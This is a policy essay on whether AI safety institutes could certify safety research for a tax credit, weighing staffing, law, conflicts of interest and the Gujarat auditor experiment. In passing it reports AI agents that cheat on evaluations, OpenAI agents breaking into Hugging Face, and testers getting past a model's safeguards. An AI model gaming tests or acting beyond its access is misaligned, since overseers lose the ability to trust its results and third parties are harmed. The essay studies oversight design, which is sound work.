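Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, so it is closer in size to the American one. France's institute, INESIA, is a partnership of existing public bodies, including the computer science institute Inria. Neither institute decides research tax claims. Both countries could still use institute scientists without changing who decides claims, because the Canada Revenue Agency can hire outside consultants and the French ministry already recruits experts from Inria.

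### Testing a model and judging a project

In November 2024 the US institute published a test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the staff measured the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. They compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models and found that it had improved in every area. They also got past its safeguards with publicly available methods.

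Someone judging the critic project would instead start by asking what engineers already knew when the work began and which training runs were experiments. The institutes are probably well placed to answer the first question, because they see models from competing developers, often before the public does.

This knowledge could also cause problems. Under Canada's test, a rival's unpublished results do not count as knowledge the company already had. If institute scientists had learned in a confidential test that a rival had already built a critic that worked on long programs, they would have to ignore this when judging the claim and could not mention it in their reasons.

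A certifier must also recognise ordinary product work that a company has labelled as safety research. Comparing a model with its predecessor is good preparation, since a reviewer would need to make a similar comparison for the critic. The US centre's staff have also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, so they know that a good score can be misleading. But a test can only show what the research did to a model, not whether the developer would have done the same work anyway to improve its product.

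Expertise in one kind of risk may not carry over to another. The American mandate does not mention scalable oversight and barely covers the bias, privacy and governance work that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to subsidise. Even within an institute's own field, reliable evaluations are "notoriously difficult" to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

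The UK institute has more direct experience of judging research. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research into keeping AI systems under human control, with the Canadian institute among its partners. Reviewers for the fund read research plans and ask whether they would make AI safer, which is much of what a certifier would do before the critic's first training run. However, a grant reviewer only has to pick the strongest proposals, not prove that the others failed a legal test.

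The institutes have shown less ability to read a company's project records. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), the physicist Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US institute, writes that it needed evaluation teams working inside and alongside the developers but had neither the funding nor the access. People who test a finished model rarely see the failed runs and changes of plan that would show what the critic's team was trying to do.

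Those records can also be expensive to read. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units developers use to charge for their models. That may be worth paying for a $10 million credit like the critic's, since it would be 4 percent of the total. Doing the same for 200 projects would cost $80 million, about as much as the UK institute's whole budget, so a certifier would have to reserve such searches for the largest or most doubtful claims.

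No institute has yet had to defend its reasons before a tribunal. When an institute reports a weakness, the developer can fix it, dispute it or ignore it, and no payment depends on the finding. A company refused $10 million would hire lawyers to scrutinise the institute's reasons. Some of Canada's advisors asserted that work was routine without explaining why, which suggests that scientists need training to justify such decisions. The institutes do at least usually set out their methods and results, though Associated Press reported in November that the US centre had stopped publishing its research.

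### What the law would have to provide

An institute can test a model by agreement with its developer, but a certificate that decides who receives public money needs a basis in statute. Otherwise a company that was refused could argue that the institute had no authority to decide. The legislature would have to specify whether the institute judges the research test, the safety test or both, and whether its decision binds the tax authority. A bill before the House of Representatives in 2026, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would have given the US centre a basis in statute and raised its funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, the bill would in effect have let the centre continue its current work with more stability. A certifying role would therefore need further legislation.

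The institute would also need information that tax law protects. In the US, section 6103 of the tax code forbids the IRS from disclosing what a company has filed unless a statute allows it. In the UK, unlawfully disclosing a taxpayer's information can be a crime. A government can avoid part of this problem by having companies send their project files straight to the certifier, as they do in Germany and did for Section 48C, which is enough for judging a plan. To check finished work, the institute would need to know which costs the company had claimed, so the law would have to let the institute and the tax authority exchange files.

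Developers would also worry about their trade secrets. Institute staff already handle unreleased models, and in March 2026 the US centre began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. It is harder to decide what a reviewer may disclose from a tax file. A reviewer reading the critic's logs might notice that the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. If the reviewer could tell colleagues who assess national security risks, developers might leave such results out of their files. If the reviewer had to keep it secret, those colleagues could be looking for a danger that the reviewer already knew about. The statute should settle this before the first application arrives, and an exception for serious dangers seems worthwhile even if it makes developers somewhat less candid.

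The institutes' lack of power to demand documents matters less for certification than for regulation. Regulators need that power because companies gain by hiding problems. A company that wants a tax credit has to prove that its research qualifies, so a certifier can refuse the claim if the company withholds its logs.

Companies would also need protection from the certifier. Carvao (2026) warns in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that government testing of models before release is risky without statutory limits, clear standards, appeal rights and timelines. Delays in that testing can hold up a product, but a late research certificate would delay only a payment, so Canada's eight weeks would be reasonable for most plans. The right to appeal matters more than the timeline, especially if companies cannot get the credit without a certificate.

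The law should also deal with liability. A developer might sue over a leaked file, or someone harmed by a model might argue that the government had vouched for it. Legislators could reduce the second risk by stating that a certificate describes a research project and is not an assessment of any product's safety. They should probably also forbid developers to use certificates in advertising.

### How many reviewers it would take

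Suppose companies submit 200 projects a year and a reviewer spends five days on each. That is 1,000 reviewer-days, or five full-time people working 200 days a year. A careful scheme would need more reviewer time, so the table adds a short check of finished work, a new reviewer for some refused companies and two extra reviewers for the largest claims. All the quantities are assumptions.

| Task | Quantity | Reviewer-days |
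|---|---|---|
| Judging the plans | 200 projects, 5 days each | 1,000 |
| Checking finished work | 200 projects, 2 days each | 400 |
| Second opinions after refusal | 20 projects, 5 days each | 100 |
| Extra reviewers for the largest claims | 20 projects, 10 days each | 200 |
| **Total** | | **1,700** |

This comes to eight or nine full-time reviewers. Five days per plan is in line with the 35 to 49 hours spent reviewing each Section 48C application, though reviewers assess different things under the two schemes.

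The energy programme also shows that an annual average can hide how many staff are needed at busy times. Reviewing about 350 applications at that rate takes between 12,000 and 17,000 hours. The awards came 12 weeks after the deadline, so the work was equivalent to 26 to 36 people working full time over that period. If all 200 safety projects arrived on the same day and the institute had eight weeks to answer, it would need about 25 reviewers for the plans alone. It could employ fewer by accepting applications all year or by paying outside experts during busy months.

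If each reviewer cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, the team would cost about $3.4 million, or around 4 percent of the UK institute's budget and a third of the US centre's annual appropriation. The cost also depends on how legislators define safety. If the eight areas proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation attracted 2,000 projects, the scheme would need about 85 reviewers and $34 million. A body built for the purpose could handle that many projects, as Germany's certification body has shown, but the work would be too much for a small institute to take on as a side task.

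An institute would find it harder to recruit qualified staff than to get funding. When Transformer described the US centre, its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. He could probably judge the critic better than almost anyone in government. But reviewing tax claims would take him away from testing models before release, where a mistake could do much more harm than a misdirected tax credit. An institute should therefore take on certification only if the government pays for a separate team.

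### Licensing or advising other reviewers

An institute could instead decide who is competent to review claims and leave most of the reviewing to them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposes this arrangement for safety audits. Under Section 112, the US centre's director would license and oversee "independent verification organizations" (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

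A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one of these organisations. The auditors would have full access to the company's records, staff and systems, and would check every six months whether it had followed its published safety plan and whether the plan was adequate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They would then report to the centre.

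The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the centre could revoke an organisation's licence for lacking independence, breaking the rules or using obsolete methods. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, let it charge fees to auditors and large developers, and allow it to pay technical experts above the normal federal pay scale. Auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited.

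Congress could add research claims to these organisations' work. An auditor who already visited the critic's developer twice a year would know its systems and could read the training logs with less work than a new auditor. The centre might then reread 20 of the 200 files, at five days each, and inspect each of ten licensed organisations for ten days a year. That would take 200 reviewer-days, or one full-time person, though others would have to set the standards and issue the licences.

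The legislation would need several changes to support the tax credit. Checking whether a company follows its safety plan is different from judging whether a project is research, so auditors would have to show that they could do both. The draft lets developers hire their own auditors, but the centre could assign them for tax credit claims. The audit rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, while the proposed credit would last ten years.

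NIST has run a comparable scheme since 1995 for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Independent laboratories test the modules against a published standard, FIPS 140, and NIST checks their reports before validating a module. Taylor credits the scheme with building a market for trustworthy products. But the scheme depends on a detailed standard, and nobody has written one for deciding whether research serves safety. If the centre licensed reviewers without such a standard, whether the critic qualified could depend on which organisation reviewed it.

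Congress has not passed the licensing plan. Its sponsors split the draft into separate bills and put the audit rules into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that it was still unclear what the new Congress would do about AI. The FRONTIER Act is not known to have had a hearing by then. If it does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

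Others have proposed different bodies to approve reviewers. Stan reported in September that California had passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. The same month, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) called for a new organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. A tax authority could use reviewers approved under either scheme, though these reviewers would need the same extra training in research claims.

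Advising the tax authority would require the least new law. According to NIST, the US centre already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies might buy. It could make a similar agreement with the IRS. It might publish a yearly summary of the methods known to catch deceptive answers, so that an examiner in 2029 could see what engineers knew in 2026. It could also give written opinions on the few claims that examiners found hardest. The IRS would still decide each claim and defend its decision in court, but with technical evidence of its own, which HMRC lacked in the Get Onbord case.

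An institute with an advisory role can help only when the tax authority consults it. French tax offices have referred fewer and fewer files to the research ministry's experts, and a busy American examiner might also decide claims without expert advice. To prevent this, the law could require the tax authority to get the institute's opinion on every safety claim above a certain size, such as $1 million of credit, and to give written reasons whenever it disagreed.

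## Could an institute certify the companies it depends on without conflicts of interest or capture?

AI safety institutes need to test models from the same developers that would make the largest safety claims. An institute that certified these developers' research would be judging companies that give it access to models, once employed some of its staff and, in Britain, help fund its research grants. Each tie is a conflict of interest because it gives the institute a reason to favour one answer. An institute that regularly acted on such reasons would be captured, putting the interests of the developers, or of some other outside group, above the public's.

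### Access that a developer can withdraw

The institutes test models only by agreement, so a developer can stop cooperating at any time. Suppose the US centre must rule on the critic's $10 million claim in March, and plans to ask the same developer in April for early access to its next model. Even without a threat from the developer, the centre's director would know that refusing the claim might mean losing months of testing, and might think that missing a danger in the new model would do far more harm than misdirecting a tax credit. The director could then approve a weak claim for the sake of public safety, and that motive makes the conflict harder to police than a bribe.

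An institute could also pressure a developer by withholding a certificate until the developer agreed to more tests. The safety company with 15 employees has no advanced model to offer, so it might get the strictest review.

The centre's budget raises a similar problem. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). If a claimant's lobbying helps fund its certifier, rivals will have reason to doubt the certificates, even though OpenAI may simply want a competent government tester.

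Legislators could give developers more to lose than the institute by making access for testing a condition of the credit. A developer that shut the institute out would then forfeit its credits for that year, whatever the institute had decided about its research. A general legal duty to allow testing would work better, because a very large developer might accept losing $10 million. With a legal right of access, the institute could refuse a claim without risking its main work of testing.

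### Reviewers who used to work for claimants

*AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed that two AI models argue while a human judges who is right. The critic project uses a similar idea. Irving later became chief scientist of the UK institute, Christiano became head of AI safety at the US centre, and Amodei runs Anthropic. If Anthropic claimed a credit for research on debate, two of the best-qualified government scientists would be judging work that grew out of a paper they wrote with its chief executive. They might judge it fairly, but a rival whose own claim had just been rejected would find that hard to believe.

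American law already addresses some conflicts of interest. A criminal statute bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, such as a claim by a company whose shares they hold. Ethics rules also generally keep new officials from working on matters involving a recent employer for a year. Neither rule deals with shared views about which research matters, which people who built a method together are likely to have.

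Recusal means that a reviewer with a tie to the claimant steps aside. How well it works depends on how strictly a government defines a tie. Suppose 40 people are competent to judge scalable oversight, and each of five large developers has recently employed, funded or hired 40 percent of them. If reviewers only have to be free of ties to the claimant, 24 remain. If they must be free of ties to all five developers, and the ties are independent of one another, about three remain:

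$$40 \times 0.6^5 \approx 3.1$$

In practice, someone who has worked for one developer is more likely to have worked for another, so ties would be concentrated among fewer people. A few more people would therefore pass the stricter test, but it would still be unworkable. The milder version is enough for certification because refusing a claim does not free money for a rival, as it does under the ranking in Section 48C. A reviewer who currently works for a competitor should still recuse themselves, mainly because the file contains trade secrets.

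Reviewers may also favor companies they hope to work for. A cooling-off period bars officials from joining a company for some time after they have ruled on its affairs. In most industries, a reviewer could work elsewhere in the meantime. But with five large developers, a reviewer who handled 40 files a year would probably have judged every developer within months. A one-year ban would then cover most of the private employers in the field, and good candidates might refuse the post.

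A government could limit the ban to people who had judged large claims and pay them while it lasted. If two reviewers left each year and each cost $400,000, the rule would cost $800,000 a year, less than a tenth of the critic's credit. The government could also borrow reviewers from universities for a year or two, since most would expect to go back.

### The institute's own research programme

The UK institute does alignment research as well as testing models, and its staff have published work on debate. An institute like this may favour a claim because it resembles the institute's own research, or because its success would show that the institute had backed the right idea. It could also reject a developer's claim because the project rests on a different theory of what makes AI safe.

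The institute's research fund, the Alignment Project, adds a financial tie. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the partners that backed the fund at its launch, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. If the institute certified Anthropic's research, it would be judging a company that supports its grants. The sums are small for Anthropic, which has good reasons to want more alignment research, but losing a partner would matter to the people who run the fund.

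To limit this conflict, the institute could exclude from certification anyone who chooses the fund's grants or has written papers with the claimant. A government could also replace company contributions with public money, at a cost of a few million pounds. It is harder to protect claimants against a research agenda that most of the institute's scientists share. For a large claim in scalable oversight, at least one reviewer should doubt that scalable oversight is safety research. That reviewer should have to support the objection with evidence, because a general objection would rule out every project in the area.

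### Pressure from the White House

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the US centre. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post had reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised where he had worked. The Daily Signal later corrected a statement in its article *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) that Burns would leave the centre altogether. The administration is not known to have explained the decision publicly.

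Chris Fall took over in late April and resigned in July. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) without giving a reason. An official said the appointment had been "always intended to be temporary", according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the White House had ousted both men. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only at the end of June, became the centre's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but had not done so by November.

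The administration also reduced what the public could see. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order.

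That order is the closest thing to an official reason. President Trump signed it on 2 June, and it directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. There is a sensible case for secrecy when a report could teach someone how to attack a network. In a letter to two White House officials, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the centre publish its research where possible, because developers and other researchers build on it.

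The centre still published some work. In July it and the UK institute released a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Khanna's letter cites this assessment, and his complaint about publication was mainly that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He asked the department to justify the removals and the publishing restrictions by 1 September, but it is not known to have replied publicly.

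By November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials cited by ABC News. Some outside experts fear political staff could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

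None of these events involved a tax credit, and some of the accounts rest on anonymous sources. But a centre whose head can lose the job within a week because of a former employer would be poorly placed to decide whether that employer receives $10 million. Burns had a conflict of interest over Anthropic, but recusal would have dealt with it and left him free to judge OpenAI, Google and all the other companies.

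Political pressure could cause false refusals as easily as false approvals. In the earlier model of 100 borderline claims, a certifier that is right 85 percent of the time wrongly refuses 7.5 of them. If one developer made ten of the deserving claims and the certifier refused them all for political reasons, wrong refusals would rise to 16.

Section 7217 of the US tax code makes it a crime for the president, the vice-president or their staff to ask the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The rule does not cover the centre, but Congress could extend it to research certificates. Congress could also give the head of certification a fixed term and require the government to send it written reasons for an early removal. Officials could still apply pressure indirectly, but at greater legal risk.

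Britain's arrangement is calmer but not separate from politics. According to Transformer, Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. Her dual role helps the institute influence policy, but it would be a weakness in a certifier. A government that wanted a developer to build data centres in Britain could easily raise the developer's unresolved tax claim with the institute through her.

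### What independence would cost

A reviewer with no connection to AI developers might not understand the critic. HMRC's officer in the Get Onbord case had no stake in the result, but HMRC lost because it had no technical evidence. The institutes learn how advanced models fail partly because developers show them models that nobody else has seen, and because some institute staff have built such models.

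The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. An academic may need a developer's models for the next paper. A private auditor wants repeat business. Tax officials work for an agency that has to reduce error and fraud, so refusing a claim may feel safer than approving it. Foundation money creates ties too. Transformer, which has criticised the administration's treatment of the US centre, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that also funds a good deal of AI safety research. A certifier that excluded everyone with a link to that funder would lose many researchers who have never worked for a developer.

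The 100-claim model gives a sense of how much bias a government could tolerate. Without bias, the certifier makes 7.5 false approvals. Suppose its ties to developers lead it to approve a share $b$ of the claims it would otherwise have refused. False approvals become:

$$7.5 + 42.5b$$

If $b$ is 30 percent, the government pays about 20 undeserving claims, compared with 43 under an audit of one claim in five. The certifier would do as badly as the audit only if it approved 84 percent of the claims it had recognised as weak. So a somewhat biased certifier that reads every file can still save the government money compared with an unbiased tax authority that reads few.

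The comparison leaves out some of the harm. The bias would mostly benefit the developers that deal with the institute most often and put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. It could also damage the institute's reputation for testing models honestly, which is probably worth more than the credit. A government therefore has reason to look for rules that reduce bias without driving away the people who understand the work.

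### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such rules can work comes from factories in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat for two years. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

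The scheme already had rules against conflicts of interest. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught submitting false reports could lose its certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

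The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. In the reformed group they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
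- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare both groups with independent measurements. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, while 59 percent of the back-check readings exceeded it. Many false readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance without looking too good.

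| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but a surplus of readings just below the limit shows that some continued. Some audit firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

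About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mainly because some of the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. They had good reason to, since the regulator had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. They expected the changes to depend on one another. For example, a central pool would not stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomise that step. They also warn that their findings may not apply in other sectors.

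### From smoke to science

Random assignment and central payment would be quite easy to use for a safety credit. Each claimant could pay the same fee whatever the result, and a registrar could pick reviewers at random from those without ties to the company. The selection would be less random than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, because only a few reviewers might understand a particular project. A developer could often guess who would review its claim, but it could not choose them, and they would not lose future work by refusing the claim.

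Back-checks are harder to copy for research claims. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of particles and a college measures 300 ten days later, the auditor was very probably wrong or dishonest. But two scientists who disagree about whether the critic project serves safety may both have done careful work. Committees at NeurIPS disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers they both reviewed, and nobody suspected corruption.

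A biased reviewer is hard to catch when there are few files to check. Suppose five reviewers each handle 40 files a year and an outside scientist rereads 20 percent of them, or eight files per reviewer. If an honest reviewer and the scientist disagree on a quarter of files, they would disagree on two of the eight on average, but on four or more about 11 percent of the time. Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 pollution readings from the auditors' reports, whereas a safety certifier might need several years to collect enough files to tell bias from chance.

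Rereading would still be worthwhile, because reviewers will probably write better reasons if they know someone may read them, and 40 files at five days each would take only one full-time reviewer. The outside scientist should check facts that have a clear answer, such as whether the logs contain the test on unfamiliar lies that the first reviewer described. The institute could also look for patterns in the disagreements, such as outside readers often rejecting approved projects from one developer but rarely from others.

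An institute should not adopt the accuracy payments used in Gujarat. A reviewer who was paid more for agreeing with a second scientist would try to predict that scientist's opinion. In a field where most experts share a view of scalable oversight, the few who disagreed would earn less, even if they were right.

### When the claimant employs or pays the reviewer

Governments often let companies arrange their own checks because the companies have the experts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the work of certifying a plane. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down.

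A House committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, published in September 2020, described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. In a January 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Delegation alone does not explain the crashes. American manufacturers had used forms of it for decades while flying became much safer, and the FAA could not have replaced all of Boeing's engineers. Congress kept the system in its 2020 reform, but required the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers chose for this work and banned interference with them. The FAA had depended on Boeing for knowledge as well as labour, and an institute that let developers' own staff judge which training runs were research would soon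 depend on developers in the same way. Reviewers should question those staff closely, as Canada's advisors do, but should write the findings themselves.

In Spain, a company that wants certainty about its research tax deduction chooses and pays an external private certifier to assess the project. The national accreditation body must approve the certifier. The company then sends the certifier's report to a ministry, usually the science ministry, which can issue its own reasoned report on whether the work is research. The ministry's report binds the tax authority.

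The Spanish scheme draws on many technical experts without putting them all on the public payroll. But the claimant picks the certifier, and a business that does research every year can switch certifiers after an unfavourable report. The ministry's review should limit the damage if its officials can recognise a weak report. Nobody appears to have tested Spain's certifiers as Duflo and colleagues tested Gujarat's auditors, so it would be unfair to assume that the Spanish certifiers are equally lenient.

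Illinois chose a similar arrangement for AI audits in 2026. From January 2028, the largest developers of advanced AI must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state's new safety law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the audit fee does not count as a financial interest. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

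The exception for fees is unavoidable if developers pay their auditors directly, but it leaves the main conflict in place. An auditor can receive the same fee for a favorable or unfavorable report this year and still lose next year's contract. Gujarat's ordinary auditors faced that problem, and there was a limit on how long they could keep a client.

It is also unclear who would catch a lenient auditor in Illinois. The law requires developers to publish their audit reports, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on screening auditors for conflicts of interest. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports. Developers only have to keep them while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward. A court might obtain one in a lawsuit, but the state could not routinely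 repeat a sample of the audits.

In July, Davis Wright Tremaine noted that neither California nor New York required independent audits. Illinois requires an audit and sets conditions for the auditor, while California's SB 813, passed in September, focuses on certifying the verifiers. A state that approves verifiers can also withdraw its approval, which gives them something to lose. Gujarat's regulator had that power before the experiment, but the power achieved little when nobody repeated the measurements.

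| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who checks the reviewer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, new rules | A random draw | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Boeing before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA |
| Spain | The claimant | The claimant | The accreditation body and a ministry |
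| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No state body with an explicit right to the full report |

### Panels, published reasons and the last word

For a large safety claim, a randomly chosen panel of three would be better than one reviewer. A developer would have to influence two people instead of one, and members could question one another's assumptions. Two members could come from outside the institute, which would make it harder for a director worried about access to steer the result. If the institute couldn't find enough reviewers without ties, it could take written evidence from a conflicted expert who would not vote. Scientists who know the critic best could then explain it without deciding who gets the money.

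If an institute published its reasons, outsiders could notice if it treated one developer more gently than another. The law should require this, because an institute can easily promise to publish and then stop, as the American pause showed. Removing the company's name will not hide much when only one developer has built a particular kind of critic. Claimants could instead agree, as a condition of the credit, that the institute may publish a short account of what was uncertain, what the team tested and why the panel accepted it. Americans for Responsible Innovation already wants claimants to publish their findings, so this would add little to what competitors learn. The institute should keep secret any details that could help an attacker, but it should then send its full reasons to a cleared official outside the centre.

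Companies can appeal if a hostile certifier turns them down, but they have no reason to appeal a certificate that a friendly one should have refused. Somebody else needs the right to challenge certificates on the public's behalf. The tax authority is the obvious candidate because it doesn't test models, has no research agenda, and loses nothing by offending a developer.

The tax authority should not have the final say on the science, because its officers would either approve whatever the institute sent or overrule scientists without the evidence to defend the decision. The authority could have a limited time to refer a doubtful certificate to a new panel, whose members had not seen the file and did not work for the institute. The company could refer a refusal to the same kind of panel. Both sides would then have an equal chance to correct a mistake, unlike in France and Canada, where only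 the company can ask for another review. The tax authority would still decide on its own whether the company had spent the money and done the work.

In the United States, the IRS and the centre both answer to the president, so splitting the decision between them would give little protection against the White House. If a company is refused for political reasons, it can appeal and a court can overturn the decision, but a politically motivated approval might never reach a judge. Congress could ask its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to recheck a random sample of approved claims each year.
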